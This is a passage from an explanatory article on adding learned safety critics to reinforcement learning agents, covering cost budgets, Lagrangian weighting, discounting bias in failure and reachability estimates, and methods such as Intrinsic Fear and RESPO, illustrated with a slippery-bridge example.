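# Adding a learned safety function to a reinforcement learning agent

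## Rewards, costs and the case for a second learned function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Engineers apply the method to robots, communication networks and industrial plants, and language model developers apply it to written responses. In many of these settings, a high reward is only part of what people want. For example, a delivery robot that is fast but falls over on one trip in ten performs badly even if its average reward is excellent. One remedy is to give the agent a second learned function that predicts only harm. This function, usually a neural network, is called a safety network. If it predicts future cost or failure from a state, or from a state and an action, it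 is called a safety critic.

### The parts of an agent

The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is its policy, written π. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, but a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its value if γ is 0.99.

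The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π, and the value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π. In a small problem, a table can hold these values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone with 10 possible actions and a state of six variables, each divided into 20 bins, for which the table needs 640 million entries. Practical agents therefore use a function approximator, a parameterised function (usually a neural network) that is fitted to data and can generalise to states not in that data. The network that predicts future reward is called the reward critic.

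Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, where its policy would choose a′. Training then moves the critic's prediction for (s, a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a′).

This target includes the critic's own prediction for the next state, so fitting the network to it is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end. However, an error in the prediction for s′ passes into the prediction for s, and the target shifts whenever the network changes.

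A target network and a replay buffer make this steadier. The target network is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the Q(s′, a′) in the target, so the target changes slowly. The replay buffer stores past steps, and training draws random batches from it, which reduces the correlation between samples. Because the stored steps come from older policies, a replay buffer suits off-policy methods, which can learn from the experience of other policies, rather than on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's experience. Bista warns that function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can together make the values diverge, even with a linear approximator and a handful of states. Safety critics that learn by bootstrapping face the same risk.

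### Costs, budgets and a bridge

To represent harm, the designer adds a second number at each step, the cost c, which is often 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The task becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the expected return under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost budget, the upper limit on J_C(π). If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs are not discounted, then J_C(π) is the probability of failure.

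For example, a robot at a fork can cross a slippery bridge or take a risk-free detour. The expected return, which accounts for falls, is 10 for the bridge and 8 for the detour. Crossing the bridge takes two steps, each with a 5% chance of a fall that ends the episode, so the true chance of a fall is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Now suppose the operator sets a budget of 5% per trip. If the robot checked only one step ahead, each step on the bridge would pass, even though the whole crossing exceeds the budget. A safety critic therefore has to predict future risk as well as assess the current step.

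Under the best policy within the budget, the robot tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to cross, and crosses on about 51% of its trips. Its average fall rate is exactly 5% and its average return is about 9.03, which is better than always taking the detour. However, the risk on each trip when it crosses is still 9.75%. A CMDP of this kind limits the average risk, so an operator who wants every trip to stay below 5% has to limit the risk of each trip separately, which leaves only the detour.

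### Why a penalty in the reward falls short

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the robot falls would leave the agent itself unchanged, but no value of λ singles out the policy that uses the 5% budget in full. The agent would maximise r − λc, so the bridge would score 10 − 0.0975λ and the detour 8, which are equal at λ ≈ 20.5. With any smaller penalty the robot always crosses the bridge. Bista makes the same point about a drone with a collision penalty of 100, which may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere is high enough. With any larger penalty the robot never crosses. At λ ≈ 20.5 every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

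The designer also can't calculate the threshold of 20.5 before training, because it depends on the fall rate and the difference in return between the routes, and both are unknown at that point. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the threshold to 205 but leaves the 5% budget unchanged. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw this effect in simulated robots in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. When they scaled the rewards by 0.1 and 10, the right weight on cost scaled with them, and training behaved very differently until they corrected for it.

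Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, generalise the complaint. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets how much of the objective to trade for the requirement, whereas the designer usually wants the requirement met at a particular level. In one of their examples, the designer wants to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. A search over penalty coefficients took seven full training runs to get near that level, while a constrained method can do it in one. They raise accountability too, because lowering a penalty has the same effect as raising a budget but looks like routine tuning instead of a visible change to the problem. Their experiments concern classifiers, not agents, and they accept fixed penalties where the quantity is a soft preference. They show that the right coefficient recovers the constrained solution in convex problems, but deep learning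 problems are rarely convex, and designers rarely know the right coefficient.

A more refined penalty applies only to the excess over the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this type generally match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, but large coefficients make the training gradients noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

The argument so far supports stating a budget and letting the weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, adjust until the policy meets it. An agent can do this by counting its falls, without a second network, so a separate critic needs its own justification. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and ventilation control, includes a variant in which the weight on the service requirement rises while the measured violation exceeds a threshold,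 and this weight is applied directly in a single reward.

### When a second network adds nothing

Fix the policy, the weight λ and the discount factor γ. Then the value of the combined signal splits into two parts:

Q of (r − λc) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λE[Σ γᵗcₜ] = Q_r − λQ_c.

The only facts in use are that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and that a constant can move outside. With λ = 10 and no discounting, the bridge is worth 10 − 0.975 = 9.025 whether one network learns the combined signal or two networks learn the parts. The ranking of actions is identical, so a second network contributes nothing to the choice between them and costs extra computation. (The identity concerns exact values. Trained networks make errors, and it does not settle which arrangement makes smaller ones.)

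In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) reached the same result by starting with a separately learned risk, Q̄. They ranked actions by ξQ − Q̄, where ξ is a weight on reward. They noted that when both terms have the same discount factor, this is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives a reward of −1/ξ when it fails.

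### When separation pays

The identity breaks, or stops being useful, in four situations.

**The weight changes during training.** A combined critic fitted at λ = 5 values the bridge at about 9.51. If λ rises to 20, the correct value is 8.05, and the critic must relearn it although nothing about the bridge has changed. Separate reward and cost critics keep their estimates of 10 and 0.0975, and the agent only has to multiply the cost estimate by the new λ. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for this reason, unlike earlier methods that trained one critic on the combined reward. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses one critic for the main objective and others for the constraints, to avoid sudden changes in the scale of the values each critic learns. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) keeps the two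 estimates separate with less computation, using one network with two output heads.

The argument is sound but limited, because a new weight soon produces a new policy, and both critics then have to adapt to that policy anyway. These reasons for the design also don't show how much it helps. The main experiments of Stooke and colleagues don't measure this, because they vary the rule that updates the weight but not the number of critics.

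**Checking a limit requires a number in the same units as the limit.** With λ = 20.5, the bridge and the detour both score about 8.0, so the combined score doesn't show which of them carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall. Geibel and Wysotzki objected to large negative rewards because they leave the size of the risk unknown. In their example of a chemical plant, the return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to include in it a penalty for an explosion that may kill people. A separate critic estimates the chance of a fall at 0.0975, which can be compared directly with the limit of 0.05. A count of falls would work as well for the policy as a whole, but it is only available afterward and averages over everything the robot did. The agent needs a prediction to judge a particular action in a particular state before the robot takes it.

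**Risk needs a different discount factor.** Discounting makes sense for reward if sooner is better than later, but it makes distant failures look unlikely when applied to risk. Suppose a robot that always takes the bridge falls on 9.75% of its trips. With γ = 0.99, its discounted fall risk is 9.7% at the foot of the bridge. If it starts a hundred steps away, its discounted risk at the start is only 3.6%, which is within the 5% budget. A single critic cannot use both discount factors, because the future part of its target would have to shrink at two rates at once.

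In practice, researchers use both discounted and undiscounted costs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* trains the policy on discounted cost and adjusts the multiplier using measured, undiscounted cost. Geibel and Wysotzki proposed something similar two decades earlier. Their algorithm learns with a discounted risk, which keeps it from oscillating, and maintains a second, undiscounted estimate to check against the limit.

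**A separate safety critic might be reusable when the task changes.** If the robot gets a new destination beyond the bridge, the reward critic is out of date, but the two slippery steps are as slippery as before. With a combined critic, the estimates of both reward and risk are lost. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk without reference to the reward, which makes reuse conceivable. However, a safety critic predicts the cost of continuing under a given policy, and a new task brings a new policy. The estimate for a robot already on the bridge carries over if the robot will walk on in any case, but the estimate at the fork depends on which route the new policy takes. Geibel and Wysotzki carried their estimates over from one weight to the next, not from one task to another, so their work provides a definition of risk that supports this fourth reason but doesn't test it.

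### An early version

Their algorithm already contains most of the later parts. They define the risk of a state as the probability of ending in an error state, give each failure a cost of 1, and learn the risk with the same kind of update as the reward values. Training starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts. The resulting policy approximates the safest one available and shows whether the limit can be met. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, relearning each time, until the estimated risk of some state exceeds the limit.

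They first tried it on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error cells along two edges, where a move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21 and the limit on risk was 0.13. The safest policy had a mean value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but put two cells over the limit. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between the two that kept every ordinary cell below the limit. They got the same policy when they repeated the experiment with discounted risk, so by their own equivalence some fixed penalty would also have found it, though the separate risk estimate showed when to stop adjusting ξ.

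In a second experiment, neural networks learned to control the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column, while keeping the tank's level within limits with a probability of 80% or 90%. The learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.0076 at 80% and 0.020 at 90%, compared with 0.0123 and 0.0484 for an earlier analytical method. But the learned controller could react to the tank's level, while the analytical method fixed its outflows in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki removed this advantage, the learned controller's deviation rose to 0.0104 at 80%, still better than the analytical method, and to 0.0622 at 90%, which was worse. This suggests that much of the original gain came from reacting to the tank's level.

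## What the safety network predicts and how it is fitted

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learned a single safety quantity, the probability of ending in an error state. Designers have since trained safety networks to predict several other quantities. An agent can't learn to avoid a danger that its safety network's target leaves out. The options are easy to compare on the two-step bridge, where the true risk of a fall is 9.75% at the foot and 5% halfway across.

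### A classifier of imminent danger

The simplest safety network takes the current state as input and outputs p, the probability of a failure within the next k steps. The label y is 1 if the robot did fall within k steps of that state and 0 if it didn't. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is small when the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. Intrinsic Fear, an early method for agents with deep networks, uses a classifier of this kind.

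At the foot of the bridge, the correct output is 0.05 if k = 1 and 0.0975 if k = 2. The label comes directly from recorded experience, so training avoids bootstrapping and the errors it spreads between states.

The weakness is the fixed window. With k = 2, a robot two steps short of the bridge has a predicted risk of zero even if its policy is certain to cross. That does no harm if the robot can still turn back at the foot of the bridge, but a car that is already sliding can't turn back. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, raise a similar objection to checks based on safe distances or time to collision, because a state that passes now can still lead to a crash. A longer window helps, but the agent then waits longer for each label, and the label depends more on what the policy did in the meantime.

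### Future cost and the probability of failure

Most agents that solve a CMDP use a safety critic that predicts further ahead. It estimates the expected discounted cost, Q_c(s, a), from a state and an action. The label has the same form as the reward critic's, with cost in place of reward: y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′). Training minimises the squared error (Q_c(s, a) − y)². With γ = 0.9, the correct value at the foot of the bridge is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.09275.

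This critic can take account of how severe each violation is and how often violations recur, but it adds everything into one average. Suppose one robot collides ten times on one trip in ten and never on the others, while another robot collides once on every trip. Both have an undiscounted expected cost of 1 per trip, although one has trouble on 10% of its trips and the other on all of them. (A critic that learns the whole distribution of total cost would tell them apart.)

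If what matters is whether a failure happens at all, the critic can predict the discounted probability of failure instead:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here I(s) is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. In a failure state, the second term is zero, so only the first failure counts and the value never exceeds 1. The label is again the right-hand side of the equation, computed with a sampled next state. The loss can be the squared error, or the cross-entropy, since the label lies between 0 and 1. SQRL, a method that screens out risky actions, uses a critic of this type.

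On the bridge with γ = 0.9, the value halfway across is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. At the foot it is

0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.045) ≈ 0.0835,

compared with a true risk of 0.0975. The result is also lower than the cost critic's 0.09275, because this formula counts the fall one step later, when the robot is already in the failure state. If the operator's limit were 9%, the agent would approve a crossing that breaks it. The critic also has no information about severity, so a scratched wheel and a destroyed robot count the same if both raise the flag.

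### Why designers discount risk anyway

The discount factor is used mainly because it makes the updates converge. If a robot stands still in a safe place, its next state is its current state. Without a discount factor, the failure-probability equation then becomes Q = Q, which every number satisfies, so if the untrained network outputs 0.3, these updates will never correct it. With γ = 0.9, the equation is Q = 0.9Q, and the only solution is 0. More generally, each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by γ or less, a property called contraction. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. If a task always ends after a few steps, as the crossing does, the updates converge without discounting.

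Discounting also shortens the span of steps involved in credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result. At γ = 0.9, a fall 44 steps ahead has a weight of only 1%, so training the critic doesn't require linking the fall to hundreds of earlier actions, most of which had nothing to do with it.

How much the bias matters depends on the limit. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected discounted cost is zero exactly in the states from which the policy never violates the constraint. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that discounting lowers the probability of safely reaching a chosen set of states but doesn't change where that probability is above zero. If the limit is zero, discounting therefore causes no problem for an exact critic.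 With a limit of 5% or 9%, the size of the critic's estimate matters, so the bias is a serious problem.

### The worst margin along the path

A failure flag gives no warning until the robot has fallen. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure forever, replaces the flag with a signed margin g(s). This could be the robot's distance from the edge of the bridge, positive while it is safe and negative once it has gone over. The network predicts the smallest margin that the robot will meet on its path if it acts as safely as it can. For a system without randomness, *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, gives the equation

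V(s) = min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. If V(s) is zero or more, a safe path exists.

This equation has the same problem with a robot that stands still. It becomes V = min{g, V}, and any number up to g is a solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted form that has only one:

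V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}.

The discount factor γ now acts as the probability that the episode continues. *λ-Reachability* (2026) uses the same equation with the signs reversed. It states that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1, and that a network can learn this solution by regression towards sampled values of the equation's right-hand side.

The discount can change the verdict, however. Suppose a robot has no way to stop, and its margins are 1.0 metre on the approach, 0.3 on the first plank, 0.2 on the second and −0.1 after it slips off. The true value is −0.1 everywhere, because the fall is certain. With γ = 0.9, working backward from the fall gives

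- second plank: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.07
- first plank: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.07) = −0.033
- approach: 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.033) ≈ +0.07.

The approach therefore counts as safe even though the robot is certain to fall. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.08, which is correctly negative. The discounted value is never below the true worst margin, so the error always makes the robot look safer than it is. This error is worse than the bias in a discounted failure probability, which stays above zero wherever a failure is possible.

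Two papers from 2026 criticize how discounting has been added to reachability. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* credits the method of Fisac and colleagues with scaling to higher dimensions but calls the way it inserts the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* argues that some discounted versions change what reachability means, and proposes an update that converges without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In numerical experiments, its results closely match conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solutions, which become impractical to compute as the number of state variables grows.

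The worst margin has other problems that no choice of discount can fix. Ganai and colleagues point out that it gives a weak training signal. If the policy becomes safer at every point except the worst one, the value of all the states before that point stays the same. An agent can also commit any number of further violations without penalty, as long as none is worse than the largest.

Chance is harder to handle. Suppose the margin on the random bridge is 0.2 halfway across, −0.1 after a fall and 1.0 on the far bank. If the critic averages over what happens next, the future term is 0.05 × (−0.1) + 0.95 × 1.0 = 0.945. The value halfway across is the smaller of this and the current margin, so it is 0.2, the same as if the bridge were perfectly safe. If the critic instead treats the slip as the move of an opponent who always picks the worst outcome, the value is −0.1, as if the bridge always collapsed.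 Neither value helps an operator check whether the chance of a fall is within a 5% limit.

### From a margin back to a probability

Ganai and colleagues deal with chance by putting the flag back into the reachability equation:

φ(s) = max{I(s), E[φ(s′)]}.

The equation uses the maximum here because a high value now means danger. Since the flag is 0 or 1, the maximum equals either 1 or the future term. Averaging over next states before or after taking the maximum therefore gives the same answer, so the network can learn from one sampled next state at a time. The two averages would not generally match if a margin replaced the flag. With a discount factor in front of φ(s′), this is the failure-probability equation in different notation.

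Their agent, RESPO, combines this estimate with a critic for expected discounted cost. In states where failure is avoidable, the agent maximises reward subject to zero cost. As the estimated probability of failure rises, the agent gives more weight to minimising cost, which should return it to safety if that is possible.

In tests on simulated robots from three benchmark suites, RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the safety-constrained methods, with few or no safety violations. In one task, a robot had to press particular buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. RCRL, an earlier agent that learned to predict the worst violation, earned slightly more reward on this task but committed more than three times as many violations as RESPO.

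An ablation gives more direct evidence about the choice of target. When Ganai and colleagues kept the probability estimate but replaced the cost critic with a worst-violation critic, costs became very high. When they kept the cost critic, dropped the probability estimate and used an ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of zero, violations were low but the reward fell close to zero. The agent needed both predictions, at least in these tasks.

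RESPO needs the probability of failure under the safest possible policy, but its data come from the current policy. Ganai and colleagues handle this by updating the probability network more slowly than the policy. When they updated the network faster, it converged to the risk of the current policy, and when they updated it even more slowly, it took too long to converge. Both changes produced an overcautious agent with poor reward.

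### The number of steps until the next cost

None of these critics predicts when the harm will occur. A network can instead output a probability for each possible number of steps until the next cost, and a probability that no cost occurs within the horizon. The input is a state, and the label is the number of steps that actually passed. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gave to that outcome.

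At the foot of the bridge, the network's correct output is a probability of 0.05 for a fall at step one, 0.0475 for a fall at step two and 0.9025 for no fall. With this output, a run that ends with a fall at step two adds −log 0.0475 ≈ 3.05 to the loss, while a safe run adds −log 0.9025 ≈ 0.10.

Several of the earlier targets can be calculated from this distribution. Adding the first two numbers gives the true risk of 0.0975. Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.81 before adding them gives the discounted value of 0.0835. The first number is the output of a danger classifier with a one-step window. The operator can therefore choose the discount factor or the window after training. A policy can also take the whole distribution as an extra input.

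The distribution still doesn't include how bad the cost will be or what follows it. Time limits also leave some labels incomplete. If a run stops after 30 steps without a cost, the designer knows only that the next cost was more than 30 steps away. The network may have few examples of costs at long delays to learn from.

### Rules that apply to a whole run

All the targets so far assume that harm happens at a particular step and can be recognised from the current state and action. Some rules also depend on earlier steps. Suppose the robot may stray from the centre line on one plank of the bridge but not on both. A robot that is off-centre on the second plank is in the same state whether or not it strayed on the first, so no cost on the current state and action can express the rule. The designer could add a record of whether the robot strayed on the first plank to the state, but only if they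 knew the rule beforehand.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a safety network for such cases. The input is a sequence of states and actions, and the label is a single verdict, safe or unsafe, on the whole sequence. At each step, a recurrent network (one that carries a summary of the past forward in a hidden vector h) outputs the log-probability that this step is safe given what came before. The sum is the score for the run:

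log P(run is safe) = Σ log P(step t is safe | sₜ, aₜ, hₜ).

The loss is the binary cross-entropy between this probability and the verdict. On the ordinary bridge, each of the two steps would contribute log 0.95 ≈ −0.051, for a sum of about −0.103 and a probability of 0.9025. A single step with a very negative value can pull down the total, which matches the definition of an unsafe run as one that contains at least one unsafe segment.

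The sum is useful because it turns one judgment about a whole run into a number for every step. A safety critic can then learn the expected sum of future log-probabilities by bootstrapping, just as it would learn future cost. Low and Kumar also give the hidden vector to the policy and the critics, so the agent can be more careful when the history so far looks unsafe.

The experiments used rules about recent behaviour. In one group of tasks, a moving average of the robot's speed had to stay below a threshold. In another, the robot could be outside a safe zone for no more than 15% of the last 20 steps. For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 runs collected from an agent that ignored safety. The safety network classified 97–99% of runs correctly. The agent then reached good returns in the main tasks with a target of obeying the rule in 90% of its runs. Without the hidden vector, it did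 worse in three tasks but still reasonably well in most, perhaps because the current state often gives clues about the past.

Low and Kumar counted violations with the true rule instead of the network's predictions, which makes these results more convincing. However, an error rate of 1–3% isn't negligible when the target allows only 10% of runs to break the rule. The accuracy was also measured on runs from an unconstrained agent, and a safer agent will produce different runs.

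### Where the labels come from

In most experiments, a simulator provides the labels. It contains the exact position of every object, so it can detect when a robot touches an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit, as in the benchmarks that Ganai and colleagues used.

On real machines, designers have to build labels from measurements. Jiang and colleagues show how much work this can take for a car that has to swerve on a slippery road. They model the car and the obstacle as rectangles and calculate how far they overlap or how far apart they are. They then add a second margin, which becomes positive when the car's steering and sliding leave the stable range. After scaling both margins to a similar size, they combine them with a smooth version of the maximum,

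h = (1/κ) log(exp(κh₁) + exp(κh₂)),

where positive values mean danger and a larger κ gives a closer match to the true maximum. The formula overstates the larger margin by at most (log 2)/κ, so it errs on the side of caution. Finally, they fit a reachability critic to recordings of real cars driven at their limits and use its output as the cost in a CMDP.

People can also judge runs. Low and Kumar argue that it is easier for a person to recognise an unsafe pattern than to demonstrate expert behaviour or score each step, although a script produced their own labels. In language-model training, developers fit cost models to human comparisons of responses.

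A label from any source covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to measure. Jiang and colleagues calculate their margin from the geometry of two rectangles and the car's stability, so a cardboard box and a child of the same size at the same distance get the same number. A label also records only what happened, not whether another action would have prevented the failure. If the label is binary, a near miss gets the same 0 as an uneventful trip.

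A safety network can learn from failures only if its data contains them, and failure labels are both the most important and the hardest to get. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning a good reachability estimate takes many samples, which is a problem when an agent has few attempts and must be safe while it learns. Recordings from extreme driving or from an unconstrained agent provide the missing data, but the risky behavior still has to happen first, in a simulator or on a test track.

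### How researchers are changing the target

Recent work tries to keep the convergence that discounting provides while limiting the harm it does. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, predict the probability that the agent reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, instead of the probability of failure. Discounting then makes the agent look too dangerous rather than too safe, so an exact critic gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success.

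On the bridge with γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of reaching the far bank is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.731, while the true probability is 0.9025. The bound is valid, but it implies a 27% risk, nearly three times the real one, and the bound gets worse as the route gets longer.

Pan and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate how much the discount has lowered the prediction. This network trains only on successful runs, with a squared-error loss, and its label at each step is γ raised to the number of steps left. Every successful crossing takes two steps, so the correct output at the foot of the bridge is 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing 0.731 by 0.81 gives 0.9025. However, the corrected number is no longer a guaranteed bound, since an error in either network can push it too high. The same correction would work for a discounted probability of failure, but it would have to learn from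 failed runs, which should be rare for a safe agent.

They also found that a success flag alone was too sparse a signal, because the agent learns nothing new until it reaches the goal. Their preferred target adds a margin that runs from −M for certain success to M for failure and can vary with the distance to the goal. Across four simulated tasks, with the correction applied to both versions, adding the margin raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 32–47% to 78–94%. However, the richer signal makes the probability less accurate. On the bridge, its guaranteed bound is 0.65 instead of 0.73, and the corrected estimate is 0.80, well short of 0.9025. Pan and colleagues accept this and describe the corrected number as a quantity to optimise rather than a certificate.

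Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, change what the reward critic predicts. They keep a worst-margin critic, Q_safe, and use it as a ceiling on the task value. Leaving out the adversarial disturbance that they also model, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a)}.

When the safety value is high, the ceiling has no effect and the agent pursues reward. A negative safety value lowers the joint value however large the reward is, so the policy can choose the action with the highest Q.

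This puts reward and safety on one scale again, so the designer has to decide how to weight them. Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a constant K, which has to be large enough that the ceiling never interferes with safe behaviour. A value of (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ) is sufficient, where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value that any safe policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 1,010. In theory any larger K also works, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact number. But they caution that large values can make training unstable, and in practice they tune K by hand. The method also aims for no failures, so like the very large penalty on the bridge, it can't use a 5% failure budget.

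In 11 simulated tasks with a disturbance that worked against the robot, Rao and colleagues' agent had a highest average cost of 0.03. On a task with a hopping robot, its average return was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a separate safety filter that also kept failures near zero. On a walking task, a Lagrangian agent had a higher average return, 3,963 compared with 2,870, but its average cost was 0.25 instead of zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their safety proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, and that the method needs a continuous, well-defined margin and a full view of the state, which real environments often don't provide.

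## Using the safety estimate to constrain policy updates

The most common way to use the safety network's estimate is to include it in the training objective, so that each update moves the policy towards high reward and away from predicted harm. The designer can fix the weight on harm in advance or let the training algorithm adjust it until the policy keeps harm within a set limit.

### Intrinsic Fear: a fixed penalty on predicted danger

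*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses the tendency of deep Q-networks to repeat fatal mistakes. These agents learn Q(s, a) with a neural network and usually take the action with the highest value. Once an agent has learned to avoid a cliff, safe experience fills its replay buffer and displaces the old falls. The network then forgets that the cliff is dangerous, and the agent starts approaching it again. A large negative reward for falling doesn't solve this, because the examples that contain it are displaced too.

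The remedy is the danger classifier described earlier, F(s), which has its own memory. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent stores the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius. Each training batch for the classifier takes half its states from each buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep all the danger states.

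The agent then subtracts the classifier's output from the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

If the next state is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The weight λ, called the fear factor, rises from zero to its full value over a set number of steps, which made training more stable.

F(s) is a danger score, not the true chance of failure, because half of every batch consists of danger states. If danger states make up 5% of real experience, a state with a true risk of 9.75% gets a score of about 0.67. The penalty also counts the same danger more than once. With a perfectly calibrated classifier and a fear radius of two, the robot would receive penalties of 0.0975λ on reaching the foot of the bridge, 0.05λ on reaching the middle, and λ if it fell. The expected total is about 0.24λ, or two and a half times the true risk multiplied by λ.

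Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves up or down by 0.01 with random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. Going past either end is fatal. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned a good policy but later collapsed into always moving uphill, and kept dying periodically. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every Intrinsic Fear agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

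In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear radius of 5 worked on only some runs. On the others, the classifier reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and the agent did far better than the ordinary one. Replaying catastrophes more often without a classifier didn't help.

They then tested Intrinsic Fear on three Atari games, with a radius of 5, a fear factor of 0.5 and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent in all three. In Asteroids it also lost fewer lives, and in Freeway it learned to score while the ordinary agent never did. In Seaquest, however, it died about as often as the ordinary agent, so a fixed penalty can raise the score without making the agent safer.

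Adding the penalty can reduce return only by a bounded amount. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classifier is accurate, and the original optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Then the new policy, which is optimal under the penalty, has an average reward per step at most λε below the original's. This is because the penalty lowers the original policy's score by at most λε, the new policy scores at least as well under the penalty, and removing the penalty can only raise the new policy's score.

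With a fear factor λ of 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the fear factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. The best policy may well exceed that because the highest rewards are next to the drop. A second bound covers classifier errors and shrinks with more training examples. Neither bound limits the number of catastrophes.

### Letting the budget set the weight

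The fear factors of 40 and 0.5 were choices made by hand, and neither corresponds to an acceptable rate of failure. The Lagrangian method starts from the budget d instead and combines the return and the excess cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest L when λ is set, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so the agent won't choose that policy. If a policy is under budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. If the cost exactly equals the budget, L equals the return for any λ.

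To improve the policy, the agent needs to know how each action compares with the policy's average behaviour in the same state. This difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The reward critic supplies A_R and the safety critic supplies A_C. Since λd doesn't depend on the policy, it drops out of the gradient, which up to a constant factor is

∇L = E[∇ log π(a|s) · (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))].

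Moving the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) makes action a more likely. The update therefore raises an action's probability if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage.

Suppose the robot at the fork crosses the bridge with probability p. Its average return is 8 + 2p and its average fall rate is 0.0975p. Crossing then has a reward advantage of 10 − (8 + 2p) = 2(1 − p) and a cost advantage of 0.0975(1 − p), so the combined advantage is

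(1 − p)(2 − 0.0975λ).

This is zero at λ = 2/0.0975 ≈ 20.5, the threshold found earlier for a fixed penalty. The 5% budget then sets p at about 51%, as before.

The multiplier also gives the rate at which the return rises with small increases in the budget. Raising the budget from 5% to 6% adds 0.01 × 20.5 ≈ 0.21 to the return.

The agent doesn't know any of these numbers in advance, so it adjusts λ after each policy update:

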